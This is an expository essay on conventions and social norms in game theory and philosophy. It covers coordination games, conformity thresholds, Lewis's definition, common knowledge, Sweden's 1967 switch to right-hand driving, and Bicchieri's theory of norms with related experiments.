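# Social norms as self-enforcing conventions: how expecting others to comply leads agents to comply

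## Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

A convention is a regularity of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity could have served instead. Examples include driving on the right, accepting certain pieces of paper as money, and using the word "cow" for cows. People mostly follow conventions like these without anyone forcing them to, and the usual explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

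Two drivers meeting on an unmarked road are enough to show the logic. The road is narrow, there is no traffic law, and the drivers have no way to signal. Each can keep left or keep right. If they pick the same side they pass each other safely, and if they pick different sides they crash. Neither minds which side it is. Give each driver a payoff of 1 for passing and 0 for crashing, and the possibilities look like this, with the first driver's payoff first:

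| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both keep right. If the first driver alone switches to the left, that driver's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the same goes for the second. Neither has a reason to move. Both keeping left is stable for the same reason. The two remaining cells are not stable, because either driver could go from 0 to 1 by switching alone. A combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone is a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, whom Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits with suggesting it in 1951 as a general solution for games. (Strictly there is a third equilibrium here, in which each driver tosses a coin. It is as fragile as it sounds: the slightest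 reason to think the other driver leans right makes right the better choice.)

A coordination game is a situation like this one, with several stable outcomes, in which each agent's best action is the one that fits what the others do. The actions that fit together can be different. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for years the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. Both parties wanted to be reconnected, which required one to call and the other to wait. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller rings back. Although the two parties act differently, the structure is the same as in the case of the two drivers, and Lewis pointed out that both are doing the same thing under the description "call back if and only if you placed the call".

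To decide where to steer, a driver needs a belief about what the other driver will do. Knowing the whole payoff table, and knowing that the other driver knows it too, may not be enough to form that belief.

### The conformity threshold

Real drivers are never quite certain of each other, so it matters how confident one has to be. Take any game with two options, A and B. Matching on A pays *a*, matching on B pays *b*, and a mismatch pays 0. Let *p* be the probability, in one player's estimate, that the other will choose A. Choosing A then has an expected payoff of *p* × *a*, and choosing B has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) × *b*. A is at least as good as B when

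*p* × *a* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *b*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ *b* / (*a* + *b*).

That fraction is the conformity threshold of A, the lowest probability of the other person complying at which complying is also one's own best choice. In the driving game *a* and *b* are both 1, so the threshold is one half, and a driver's best choice is whichever side the other driver seems more likely to take. If matching on A pays 3 and matching on B pays 2, the threshold for A is 2/5. People therefore need less confidence that others will comply when the convention is the more rewarding one.

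If two people play the second game and each thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the other will choose A, both think the other is more likely to choose B. But A has an expected payoff of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and B only 0.55 × 2 = 1.10, so both choose A. Seeing the other choose A gives each reason to raise that estimate substantially. If they start at 35 per cent instead, A is worth 1.05 and B is worth 1.30, so both choose B. Each gets 2 instead of 3, along with new evidence that people around them choose B. The players reason soundly in both cases, but their starting beliefs fall on opposite sides of the 40 per cent threshold and lead to different behaviour, which then reinforces the expectations that produced it.

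The threshold changes when a mismatch is worse for one option than for the other. In one of Lewis's examples, matching on A has a payoff of 3 and choosing A alone has a payoff of −26, while matching on B gives 1 and choosing B alone gives 0. The threshold for choosing A is then 0.9, so someone who is 80 per cent sure that the other person will choose A should still choose B, giving up the chance of 3 to avoid the risk of −26. With more than two options there may be no single threshold, because it can matter *how* the others would fail to comply. In a three-option case Lewis described, the confidence a player needs is 0.5, 0.9 or about 0.95, depending on which wrong choice that player thinks the other would make.

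Sometimes people cannot be confident enough that others will comply. Lewis imagined a millionaire who offers to split his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but who keeps the money if even one does not. Lewis said he would keep his $10. If the fortune is a million dollars, each share is $1,000, so sending the $10 makes sense once there is a 1 per cent chance that all the others will pay. But if the 999 others decide independently, each must be about 99.5 per cent likely to pay for that chance to reach even 1 per cent.

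### From Hume's rowers to Lewis's definition

David Hume described the idea long before game theory existed. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he gave the example of two men rowing a boat, which moves properly only if they row in time. Which rhythm they use hardly matters, so each matches the stroke he expects from the other, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Hume used the rowers as a model for property. I leave your goods alone provided that you leave mine alone, you reason likewise, and a rule of possession develops without either of us explicitly agreeing to it. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, reads the passage as an early version of the modern theory, partly because Hume added that such rules arise gradually, as people learn from repeated experience that breaking them has bad consequences.

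Many conventions can't have begun with an explicit agreement. Hume thought that promising itself rests on convention, so a promise could not have been the origin of all conventions. Language is an even clearer case, because people would already need a language to agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) cites Bertrand Russell's joke about a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to agree to call a cow a cow.

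The example of the rowers doesn't explain how they coordinate the first stroke, or how people in general form expectations when several outcomes are equally good and they can't talk. The economist Thomas Schelling took up this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked his students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association's account, many of them chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out as the natural one even though nobody has arranged it. It doesn't have to be the best solution. Lewis later remarked that it could even be uniquely bad, as long as people notice it and expect each other to notice it.

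Lewis combined the ideas of Hume and Schelling. He was responding to W. V. Quine, who had argued that the supposed conventions of language can't be much like ordinary conventions, since nobody ever agreed to them. Lewis replied that agreement is only one source of the expectations people need to coordinate, and that precedent is another. If we met at a certain place last week, each of us has some reason to go back there, and going back sets another precedent. He summed up this loop as "we're here because we're here because we're here".

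His definition is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). It applies to a population that repeatedly faces the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behavior is a convention when the following five conditions are true and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on).

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. Drivers in the United States keep right.
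2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver coming round a bend counts on the oncoming car being in the other lane.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. All drivers rank "everyone on the right" and "everyone on the left" far above a mixture.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. If every driver except one keeps right, the others want that last driver to keep right as well.
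5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, about which the same would hold. If all drivers but one kept left, everyone would want the last one on the left too.

The fourth clause requires more than a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no one wants to change their own action. Lewis also required that no one want anyone else to act differently. In his example, many people at a party like to dress as the majority does, but also want a few badly dressed guests to sneer at. When everyone dresses in the same style, no one regrets their own outfit, so the outcome is an equilibrium. It isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because the guests who want someone to sneer at wish that someone else had dressed differently. Lewis admitted that readers might not accept this conclusion.

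The fifth clause is included because a convention could have been otherwise. Everyone eats, but nobody thinks of eating as a convention, since no other practice could have taken its place. The clause also picks out the cases in which people's behavior depends on what they expect of others. If keeping right were the only stable outcome, perhaps because the left-hand side of every road was a ditch, drivers would keep right whatever they believed about each other, and a theory based on expectations would not be needed to explain why.

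Critics have challenged almost every part of Lewis's definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the main objections. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. They surely speak it by convention, yet they don't know that an alternative exists, so the fifth clause can hardly be common knowledge among them. This objection seems right, but the theory needs only a small change to meet it, which is to require that an alternative exist without requiring people to know about it. Seumas Miller challenged the requirement of an alternative itself, using Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or hares separately. A hare hunter doesn't care what the others hunt, so hunting hares fails Lewis's fourth clause and can't serve as the alternative, yet hunting stag still looks like a convention.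 In his first chapter, Lewis had counted catching rabbits as a convention under a looser definition, which is adequate for most purposes and requires only that nobody would be better off if another hunter switched.

To count as a convention, an equilibrium must also be a regularity. In *Social Norms*, Young (2007) considered two people who can share a dollar if their demands total no more than a dollar, and who otherwise get nothing. If one demands 43 cents and the other 57, neither can gain by changing his demand alone, so this is an equilibrium, but it is peculiar to those two people. A fifty-fifty split is a convention because it is customary and everyone knows that it is.

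Driving remains a self-enforcing convention even though police fine people for driving on the wrong side, which gives drivers a second reason to comply. Adding a fine worth 0.1 for keeping left to the payoffs in the table lowers the threshold for keeping right from 0.5 to 0.45, but both conventions remain equilibria. Lewis likewise said that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, regardless of the highway patrol.

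### Convention, social norm and shared habit

Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, and people expect it of each other, but the practice isn't a convention because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) observes, it does not depend on whether one expects others to do the same. A rough test for a convention is to ask what a person would do on learning that everyone else was about to stop. People would still brush their teeth, but a driver who learned that everyone else was about to switch to the other side of the road would switch too.

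*Convention for One* argues that some private routines are conventions after all, between a person's earlier and later selves. In one of its examples, a woman who can't remember in the morning whether she took a pill during the night starts tipping the bottle over to signal to herself that she did. She could just as well have made the upright bottle mean "taken". Brushing one's teeth before bed can likewise be an arbitrary way of dividing the day's chores. The argument is persuasive, but it concerns only *when* a person brushes, and other people's brushing still plays no part in it. Private conventions also tend to be easier to change than social ones such as driving on the right, since only one person has to change her mind.

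Social norms also differ from conventions in that self-interest may not be enough to make people follow them. A selfish driver does best to keep right when everyone else does, but a selfish person may well do best to walk to the front of a queue when everyone else waits in line. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 account is designed for cases like the queue. It holds that people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe both that others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think one *ought* to follow it (a normative expectation). Expecting others to comply is enough to make a driver keep right, but it may not be enough to keep someone in a queue, and can even tempt them to cut in.

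Writers use the term "social norm" differently. Young applies it to every self-enforcing pattern, from table manners to moral duties. He has a decent reason for not separating conventions sharply from norms, since in practice several motives often sustain the same behaviour. Foot binding in China, for example, improved a daughter's marriage prospects, which is a matter of coordinating with what other families want, and it also signalled her family's rank. Bicchieri reserves "social norm" for rules backed by normative expectations, and this report uses her narrower sense from here on. Her distinction is useful even if some cases straddle it, because a convention and a norm can fail for different reasons. A driver will abandon a convention after losing confidence that others will follow it, whereas a person may jump a queue while fully trusting everyone else to wait.

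Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. Someone who drives on the left where people drive on the right goes against what the others expect and want, and presumably against his own wishes too, so they will blame him or stop trusting him. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency. Rational agents could in principle follow one of Lewis's conventions for years without thinking that anyone *ought* to or reproaching a person who broke it.

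## How expectations of others sustain a convention

Until September 1967, Swedes drove on the left. A Swede driving to work in the spring of that year had seen thousands of cars keep left and expected the next one to do the same. She could also assume that other drivers had seen much the same traffic and so expected her to keep left too. Keeping left was therefore her best choice, and by doing so she gave everyone who passed her more evidence that people keep left.

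A driver predicts what others will do from how they have driven before, and chooses her side of the road accordingly. Her choice then becomes evidence for the next driver. She also has to consider what other drivers believe, because they are choosing too. Records of past tides are enough to predict the next tide, but an oncoming driver steers according to what he expects her to do. If she came to suspect that he expected her to drive on the right, his long record of keeping left would no longer reassure her.

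The loop between expectation and compliance can break in several places. A driver who has just crossed a border has plenty of evidence, but it is about drivers in the country they left. Someone may be fairly sure that others will comply and still fall short of the conformity threshold, because the harm from being wrong is too great. Conformity that nobody sees doesn't lead others to expect more of it, so a practice can fade while most people still follow it in private.

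Beliefs about other people's beliefs can by themselves determine whether people act together, as in a model by Michael Chwe that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes. Four people are each willing to join a revolt if at least three people take part, counting themselves. Each knows how willing their own contacts are, and everyone knows who is in contact with whom. Suppose the contacts form a square, with Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee at the corners in that order. Ann knows that she, Ben and Dee are willing, which is enough for a revolt, and each of the others also knows of three willing people, but nobody joins. Ann doesn't know whether Cal is willing, and he might never join. If he wouldn't, Ben, who knows nothing about Dee, couldn't count on three people and would stay at home. Ann therefore can't count on Ben, so she stays at home too.

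If the same number of links instead connect Ann, Ben and Cal to one another, and Dee only to Cal, then Ann, Ben and Cal know that all three of them are willing, know that the others know it, and so on. They can now safely revolt, even though nobody has become more willing.

### Common knowledge

Ann, Ben and Cal now have common knowledge that they are willing, whereas in the square everyone only knew that enough people were willing. A puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 shows how much this difference can matter. In one version, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark are at a picnic, and Cathy and Mark have barbecue sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face. All three can see at least one messy face, so they all know that somebody is messy. But Cathy doesn't know that Mark knows this, because as far as she knows her own face may be clean, and then Mark would see two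 clean faces.

The cook then announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy person has wiped their face. At the first ring nobody moves. If Mark had seen two clean faces, he would have known that he was the messy one and wiped his face, so Cathy concludes that he saw a messy face, which must be hers. Mark reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring they both wipe their faces. With ten messy people it would take ten rings. Everyone already knew that someone was messy, but because the cook announced it to them all together, they could draw conclusions from each other's behaviour.

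Sweden's change to driving on the right depended on an announcement of this kind. More than four fifths of voters had chosen to stay on the left in a 1955 referendum, but parliament decided on the change anyway in 1963. The authorities set a single moment for the whole country, 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, and a long publicity campaign made the date hard to miss. They kept most private traffic off the roads that night. The remaining drivers stopped shortly before five, crossed to the right-hand side and waited until five to drive on.

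Judging by past traffic alone, drivers would have expected others to keep left, and most people wanted to stay on the left. But even a driver who had voted against the change had good reason to keep right on Monday morning, because she expected everyone else to. New signs and the police also helped. If the government had instead sent each driver the same instructions in a confidential letter, everyone would still have known about the change. But a driver approaching a bend would have had to wonder whether the oncoming driver had read his letter, and whether he trusted her to have read hers.

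No one can think through an endless series of "everyone knows that everyone knows", but Lewis showed in *Convention* that a few conditions generate the whole series. Applied to the Swedish announcement, the conditions are roughly these.

1. Every driver has reason to believe that the announcement took place.
2. The announcement gives every driver reason to believe that all the others have reason to believe it took place.
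3. The announcement gives every driver reason to believe that traffic will keep right.
4. Drivers have similar background information and similar ways of drawing conclusions, and have reason to believe this of each other.

The first and third conditions give me reason to believe that traffic will keep right. The second gives me reason to believe that you heard the announcement too, and the fourth that you draw the same conclusion from it as I do. So I have reason to believe that *you* have reason to believe that traffic will keep right. I drew this further conclusion from the announcement as well, so by the fourth condition you can draw it about me. Each round of this reasoning adds another level. These are only reasons to believe, which people may never turn into actual thoughts, so the series can be infinite even though people's minds are finite. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge"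 unfortunate, because what people have reason to believe in this way may not be knowledge, or even true.

### Focal points, precedent and Gilbert's objection

Often nobody makes an announcement, and people have to find a focal point, as Schelling's students did when they chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling also described a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. She can't simply predict where he would wander, because he is trying to predict where she will look. They each need a place so obvious that both are sure it is obvious to both. If they both love cappuccino, and both know it, the coffee bar may work.

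In Lewis's account, a convention can start with a focal point like this, an agreement, or luck. Precedent then sustains it, because after enough repetitions the usual meeting place stands out so strongly that each person confidently expects the other to go there.

Gilbert objected that a perfectly rational person has no reason to choose an option just because it stands out. Suppose that husband and wife are both perfectly rational, that this is common knowledge, and that the second floor stands out. She should go there if he will. He will go if he has reason to, and he has reason to if she will go, so her reasoning leads back to whether she will go. Nothing in the theory of rational choice implies that anyone should go to the place that stands out.

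Gilbert (1990), in *Rationality, coordination, and convention*, argued that precedent doesn't make it rational for people to expect each other to repeat a past choice. If a couple met on the second floor last week, whether each should go there again still depends on whether the other will. Nor is it enough that one meeting place is better for both of them, because either should still go to the worse one if they expect to find the other there. Gilbert suggested that such expectations may be rational only if people have commitments of the kind that agreements create.

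In the same issue of *Synthese*, Miller (1990), in *Rationalising conventions*, also asked what could justify the belief that others will conform. Part of his answer was that people adopt procedures, choosing a series of future actions at once, so a driver doesn't decide again at every bend which side to keep to. This is realistic, but the same problem arises for procedures, since keeping left is worth adopting as a procedure only if other people have adopted it too.

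Gilbert seems to be right that people need more than rationality to coordinate reliably when their options are equally good. In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory of which equilibrium rational players will choose. Under that theory, two people who want to meet at one of two equally good restaurants should each choose at random, so they miss each other half the time. Real people do much better, so they must be relying on something besides rationality and the payoffs.

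Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common knowledge, salience and convention*, argued that Lewis had already supplied the missing part of the explanation, which game theorists had overlooked. In their reconstruction, a person has reason to believe whatever follows from the ways of reasoning she accepts, which include induction as well as deduction. The wife can infer that she and her husband will probably meet on the second floor because they always have. She doesn't derive this prediction from his reasons for going, so she avoids Gilbert's circle. Her husband also has a reason to go there, because he has made the same induction about her. This answers an objection Gilbert could raise, that the husband, unlike the weather, can't be predicted by induction alone because he will go only if he has reason to.

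Precedent can coordinate two people only if they extend it in the same way. Suppose they have always met on the second floor of a shop, next to the winter coats, and the shop moves the coats to the third. One might think they meet on the second floor, and the other that they meet by the coats. Their experience fits both descriptions equally well. Sugden concluded that learning from experience can't replace salience in explaining conventions, because people who learn also need a shared sense of which patterns are natural to continue. People who grew up together usually have this shared sense, and it is enough for most everyday conventions. But it is a fact about their psychology, and strangers may not share it.

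Another reply drops the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose there are two places to meet, and one person in ten goes to the one that stands out without thinking about it. I have no idea what the other nine will do, so I treat them as tossing coins. The probability that the person I'm trying to meet will go to the salient place is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That is above one half, so I should go there too. Someone who expects to meet a person who reasons like me can be even more confident that the other will be there. A few unreflective people are therefore enough to give everyone else a reason to go, and the reasoning isn't circular because it starts from people who aren't reasoning about others at all. Gilbert's conclusion still holds if it is common knowledge that no such people exist, but no real population meets that condition.

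Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach also developed the idea of team reasoning, in which a person asks "What should *we* do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will do?" If the couple would do best by following the rule "go to the place that stands out", each goes there to do their part. The same reasoning leads them to the better of two meeting places when one is better for both. A wife who doubted that her husband was reasoning this way would be foolish to do her part alone, so she needs some evidence about how he thinks, as she does in the other accounts.

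*Coordination and Hyperrationality* (2018) accepts that agents who are rational in the game theorist's sense may fail to coordinate, but argues that fully rational people can succeed by using the freedom that rationality leaves them. If two people want to meet on one of two floors, and rationality allows both floors but requires neither, each may simply choose the second. This shows that they *can* meet without a joint agreement, but it gives neither of them grounds to expect that they will.

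Gilbert holds that the parties to a convention are jointly committed to a principle, so they owe it to each other to comply. In *Social Convention Revisited* (2008), she did not regard this as incompatible with Lewis's theory, and thought that anyone who wants to understand social order should consider both.

### How much a convention requires people to know

Suppose the husband and wife each go to the second floor because each believes the other goes there mindlessly. They meet every time, but Lewis denied that they would be following a convention, because each is wrong about why the other goes. The same problem arises if they are right about that but wrong about what the other believes about them, and so on for beliefs about those beliefs. Lewis required common knowledge to exclude all such mistakes.

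Burge's example of an isolated people who think their language is the only possible one suggests that this account credits the parties to a convention with too much understanding of what they are doing. Burge thought a language is arbitrary because of "the logic of the situation". It came about by historical accident, and its speakers could have learned a different one with about as much effort. Both are true whether or not the speakers know it.

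The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the economist Ken Binmore among the critics of Lewis's common knowledge requirement. Binmore objected that almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. Since everyday conventions do work in large societies, he concluded that common knowledge shouldn't be part of their definition. Even in Sweden, someone on the road that Sunday must have been unsure that everyone else had heard.

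The philosopher Harvey Lederman has argued that people never have common knowledge. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. It seems obvious to both that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But eyesight is inexact, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it would look 298 cm tall to Alice. After about two hundred such steps, the chain reaches a height of 100 cm, so by this argument Alice and Bob lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Daniel Immerman replied that the argument needs every height along the way to be a live possibility. If Alice and Bob both know that someone has stolen all the masts between 100 and 300 cm, the chain has a gap and the argument fails. He thinks such gaps are common.

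If common knowledge is scarce, coordination that depends on it will be hard to achieve. An example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein seems to show that coordination sometimes does depend on it. Two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, want to have dinner where their favourite chef is cooking. He is at restaurant A with probability 0.51 and at restaurant B with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi finds out which. Meeting where he is cooking is worth 2 to each of them. Anyone who goes to B while her friend goes to A loses 4, because of the parking, and every other result is worth 0. So when the chef is at B, it makes sense for either friend to go there only if the probability that the other will be there is at least 2/3.

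Lizzi and Joanna arrange that Lizzi will e-mail Joanna if the chef is at B. Their computers automatically confirm every message, including confirmations, but each message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is probably at A, so she goes there. Suppose Lizzi has sent her message but received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message has arrived. Lizzi therefore thinks that Joanna has probably heard nothing and is going to A, so she goes to A as well. If Joanna has the message but no answer to her confirmation, she concludes by the same reasoning that Lizzi is probably going to A. This reasoning applies at every later step, so they both go to A even after seventeen messages.

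Rubinstein himself found this counterintuitive. Binmore blamed a simplifying assumption in the game. He and Larry Samuelson had shown earlier that when sending or attending to messages reduces their payoffs, people don't send long strings of confirmations, or don't read them.

Suppose there are no confirmations and one message in a hundred gets lost. When the chef is at B, Lizzi sends a single e-mail and is 99 per cent sure that Joanna has it. Going to B is then worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 to her, and going to A is worth nothing. Joanna, if she gets the message, knows that Lizzi will be at B, so they meet there 99 times out of 100. In Rubinstein's version, the confirmations undermined coordination because a missing one cut Lizzi's confidence that Joanna had her message from 99 per cent to just under 50.

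Lederman traced the puzzle to a different assumption, that the players' rationality is common knowledge. If Joanna thinks it likely enough that Lizzi would go to B even against her own interests, they can meet there after a few messages. As with the unreflective tenth of the population, it helps that people aren't sure how rational everyone else is.

When the single message arrives, Lizzi and Joanna have what Dov Monderer and Dov Samet call common *p*-belief, with *p* equal to 0.99. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. Unlike common knowledge, common *p*-belief allows a little doubt at each level. Suppose a group has common *p*-belief in an announcement, and *p* is at least as high as the conformity threshold. If people comply whenever they have that belief, each of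 them is confident enough in the others for complying to be her own best choice. A public announcement can therefore start a new convention if nearly everyone hears it and nearly everyone thinks nearly everyone has heard it.

An established convention needs even less. A driver who has watched the traffic for years only needs enough confidence, above the threshold, that the next car will keep to the usual side. She can drive safely with no view about what its driver believes, or even while thinking of him as an automaton. This wouldn't satisfy Lewis's definition, but it is enough to keep the convention going. Other drivers' beliefs start to matter to her when their past behaviour stops being a good guide, as it did in Sweden at five o'clock that Sunday morning.

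## Norms that cost something to follow

A driver who is confident that the next car will keep left has all the reason she needs to keep left herself. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of confidence gives a person no reason to cooperate. Take two flatmates, Nora and Sam, who share a kitchen. After cooking, each can clean up or leave the mess. Both like a clean kitchen, but cleaning is a chore, and the best thing of all is to let the other person do it. The payoffs might look like this, with Nora's first:

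| | Sam cleans | Sam leaves the mess |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora cleans** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Nora leaves the mess** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Nora is certain that Sam will clean, she gets 2 by cleaning too and 3 by leaving the mess. If she is certain that he won't, she gets 0 by cleaning and 1 by leaving it. Whatever she expects, she gets 1 more by leaving the mess, and so does he. In the only Nash equilibrium, neither cleans and each gets 1, though both would get 2 if they both cleaned. More trust wouldn't help, because if Nora trusts Sam to clean, she stops worrying about doing all the work but can also expect to get away with doing none.

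Now suppose Nora would feel guilty about leaving her mess to someone who cleans up after himself, and that this guilt lowers her payoff by *k*. She feels no guilt if Sam is as messy as she is, so only her payoff from leaving the mess when he cleans changes, to 3 − *k*. If *k* is less than 1, she still leaves the mess. If *k* is more than 1, her best reply is to do whatever Sam does. If Sam feels the same way, they are now in a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both clean and one in which neither does.

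Nora's conformity threshold follows as before. Let *p* be the probability, in her estimate, that Sam will clean. Cleaning is worth 2*p*, and leaving the mess is worth *p* × (3 − *k*) + (1 − *p*). Cleaning is at least as good when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + (*k* − 1)), which is simply 1/*k*.

In the longer form of the threshold, the first 1 in the denominator is what Nora loses by cleaning when Sam doesn't, and *k* − 1 is what she loses by leaving the mess when he does clean. The probability she assigns to Sam cleaning must be at least 1/2 if *k* is 2, and at least 2/3 if *k* is 1.5.

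If both flatmates have a *k* of 1.5 and each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will clean, both leave the mess. Each would have cleaned if they had been more confident that the other would, but now each has evidence that the other won't. Someone looking at the kitchen couldn't distinguish them from two people who don't care whether it is clean.

### Bicchieri's theory

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, argued that social norms work by turning dilemmas into coordination games. She defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and have a conditional preference for following it, meaning they prefer to follow it only if they have the right empirical and normative expectations. For some people, this preference also depends on believing that others may punish or reward them.

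In the kitchen example, *p* is Nora's empirical expectation, and her *k* depends on her normative expectation. If she came to think that Sam saw nothing wrong with leaving a mess for others, she might stop feeling guilty. Without the guilt, she would be back in the prisoner's dilemma, even if she were certain that he would clean.

Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist while nobody follows it. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda. Turnbull reported that they mended their roofs at night, so that no one could offer help and put them in debt, and hunted alone so as not to have to share. People without a norm of reciprocity would have had no reason to go to this trouble. (Other anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's picture of the Ik, but the example works even as a hypothetical one.)

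Following a norm is also different from being kind, although both can lead to the same behavior. Bicchieri suggested a way to tell them apart. People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they expect cooperation would choose again, this time knowing that the other player must do the opposite of whatever they do. A kind person should still cooperate if the sacrifice isn't too large, since the other player gains by it. A person who was only following a norm has no reason to, because the other player won't comply.

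Bicchieri expressed the norm follower's preferences as a utility function, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, write as follows:

*Uᵢ*(*s*) = *πᵢ*(*s*) − *kᵢ* × max max { *πₘ*(*Nⱼ*(*s₋ⱼ*), *s₋ⱼ*) − *πₘ*(*s*), 0 }

- *s* is the combination of actions that all the players take, and *πᵢ*(*s*) is the material payoff that player *i* gets from it.
- *j* is the player who breaks the norm, who may be *i* or someone else.
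- *s₋ⱼ* is what everyone except *j* does, and *Nⱼ*(*s₋ⱼ*) is what *j* ought to do in response.
- *πₘ*(*Nⱼ*(*s₋ⱼ*), *s₋ⱼ*) is what another player, *m*, would have received if *j* had complied. Subtracting *πₘ*(*s*), what *m* actually received, gives *m*'s loss. The zero is there so that only losses count.
- The inner maximum picks out the largest loss among the players other than *j*. The outer one ranges over the combinations of other people's actions for which the norm prescribes something to *j*, and matters only if the norm applies to several players at once.
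- *kᵢ* is *i*'s sensitivity to the norm, which is zero for someone who doesn't care about it.

A norm follower's utility is her material payoff minus her sensitivity times the largest loss that a violation causes anybody. When Nora leaves her mess to Sam after he has cleaned, he gets 0 instead of 2. With a sensitivity of 1, she loses 2, the same as if *k* were 2 in the simpler model. The formula also counts violations by Sam, so if he leaves the mess to her, she gets 0 and loses another 2. Cleaning is now worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to her, while leaving the mess is worth 1 in either case, so her threshold rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Because a norm follower also minds being the victim of a violation, she needs more confidence that others will comply before she complies herself.

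Bicchieri seems to have overlooked this effect in her own example, where the payoffs are 4, 2, 1 and 0 and both players have a sensitivity of 2. She concluded that a norm follower will cooperate if the other player is more than 1/2 likely to be one too. But in her table, cooperating gives 2 if the other player cooperates and −4 if they defect, while defecting gives 0 and 1 respectively. At a probability of 1/2, cooperating is worth −1 on average and defecting 0.5. Cooperating is better only when the probability is above 5/7.

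Counting only the largest individual loss creates a more serious problem. If I cheat on my taxes, millions of people each lose a tiny fraction of a penny, so the formula gives me almost no reason to feel bad. Yet Bicchieri held that norm followers, unlike merely benevolent people, keep complying in large anonymous groups. She and Sontuoso later proposed a version that adds up everyone's losses, so the guilt is at least proportional to the total harm. It also includes the empirical expectation in the formula, by setting the guilt to zero for anyone who doesn't believe that the others will follow some rule.

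### Experiments that change expectations

If compliance depends on two expectations, changing either should change what people do. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested this with dictator games, in which one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some dictators learned what most earlier participants had done, and others learned what most earlier participants thought one ought to do. Each message pointed to either generosity or selfishness, and further groups received both kinds of message. When the messages did not conflict, both kinds affected the dictators' expectations and choices. When one pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the message about what people had done made a difference.

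The other dictators' choices had no effect on anyone's payoff in the current game, so a dictator who heard that others had been selfish didn't need to protect herself against them, as Nora might need to against Sam. She seems to have felt less obliged to be generous. This is good evidence for a conditional preference, though it doesn't show that normative expectations are unimportant. A dictator who hears that people recommend generosity and then keep the money may doubt that they meant it.

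The following year Bicchieri and Chavez published an experiment on whether people follow a norm when others can't tell if they have. They used an ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The proposer could offer an even split, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin flip choose between those two divisions. Most participants believed that most others would consider both the even split and the coin flip fair. The coin flip was the more profitable of these two fair options, since it gave the proposer $6.50 on average if the responder accepted.

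According to the encyclopedia, proposers chose the coin most often when everyone knew about it and responders could see whether the proposer had used it. When responders didn't know that the coin existed, proposers chose the even split considerably more often than the coin. In a third condition, responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether an $8–$2 offer had come from it. Proposers then most often took the $8 outright, which a responder might attribute to bad luck.

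Many of these proposers were fair only as far as others could check. But responders could reject an obviously greedy offer, so the experiment can't separate respect for other people's expectations from fear of losing the money.

People also exploit uncertainty about *which* norm applies. In a trust game, an investor can send money to a trustee, who can send some back. When Xiao and Bicchieri gave both players the same amount to start with, most trustees returned something. When the investor started with twice as much, a trustee could make the final amounts equal by keeping everything. Most did, although a norm of reciprocity still required them to send some back.

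### Sanctions and who pays for them

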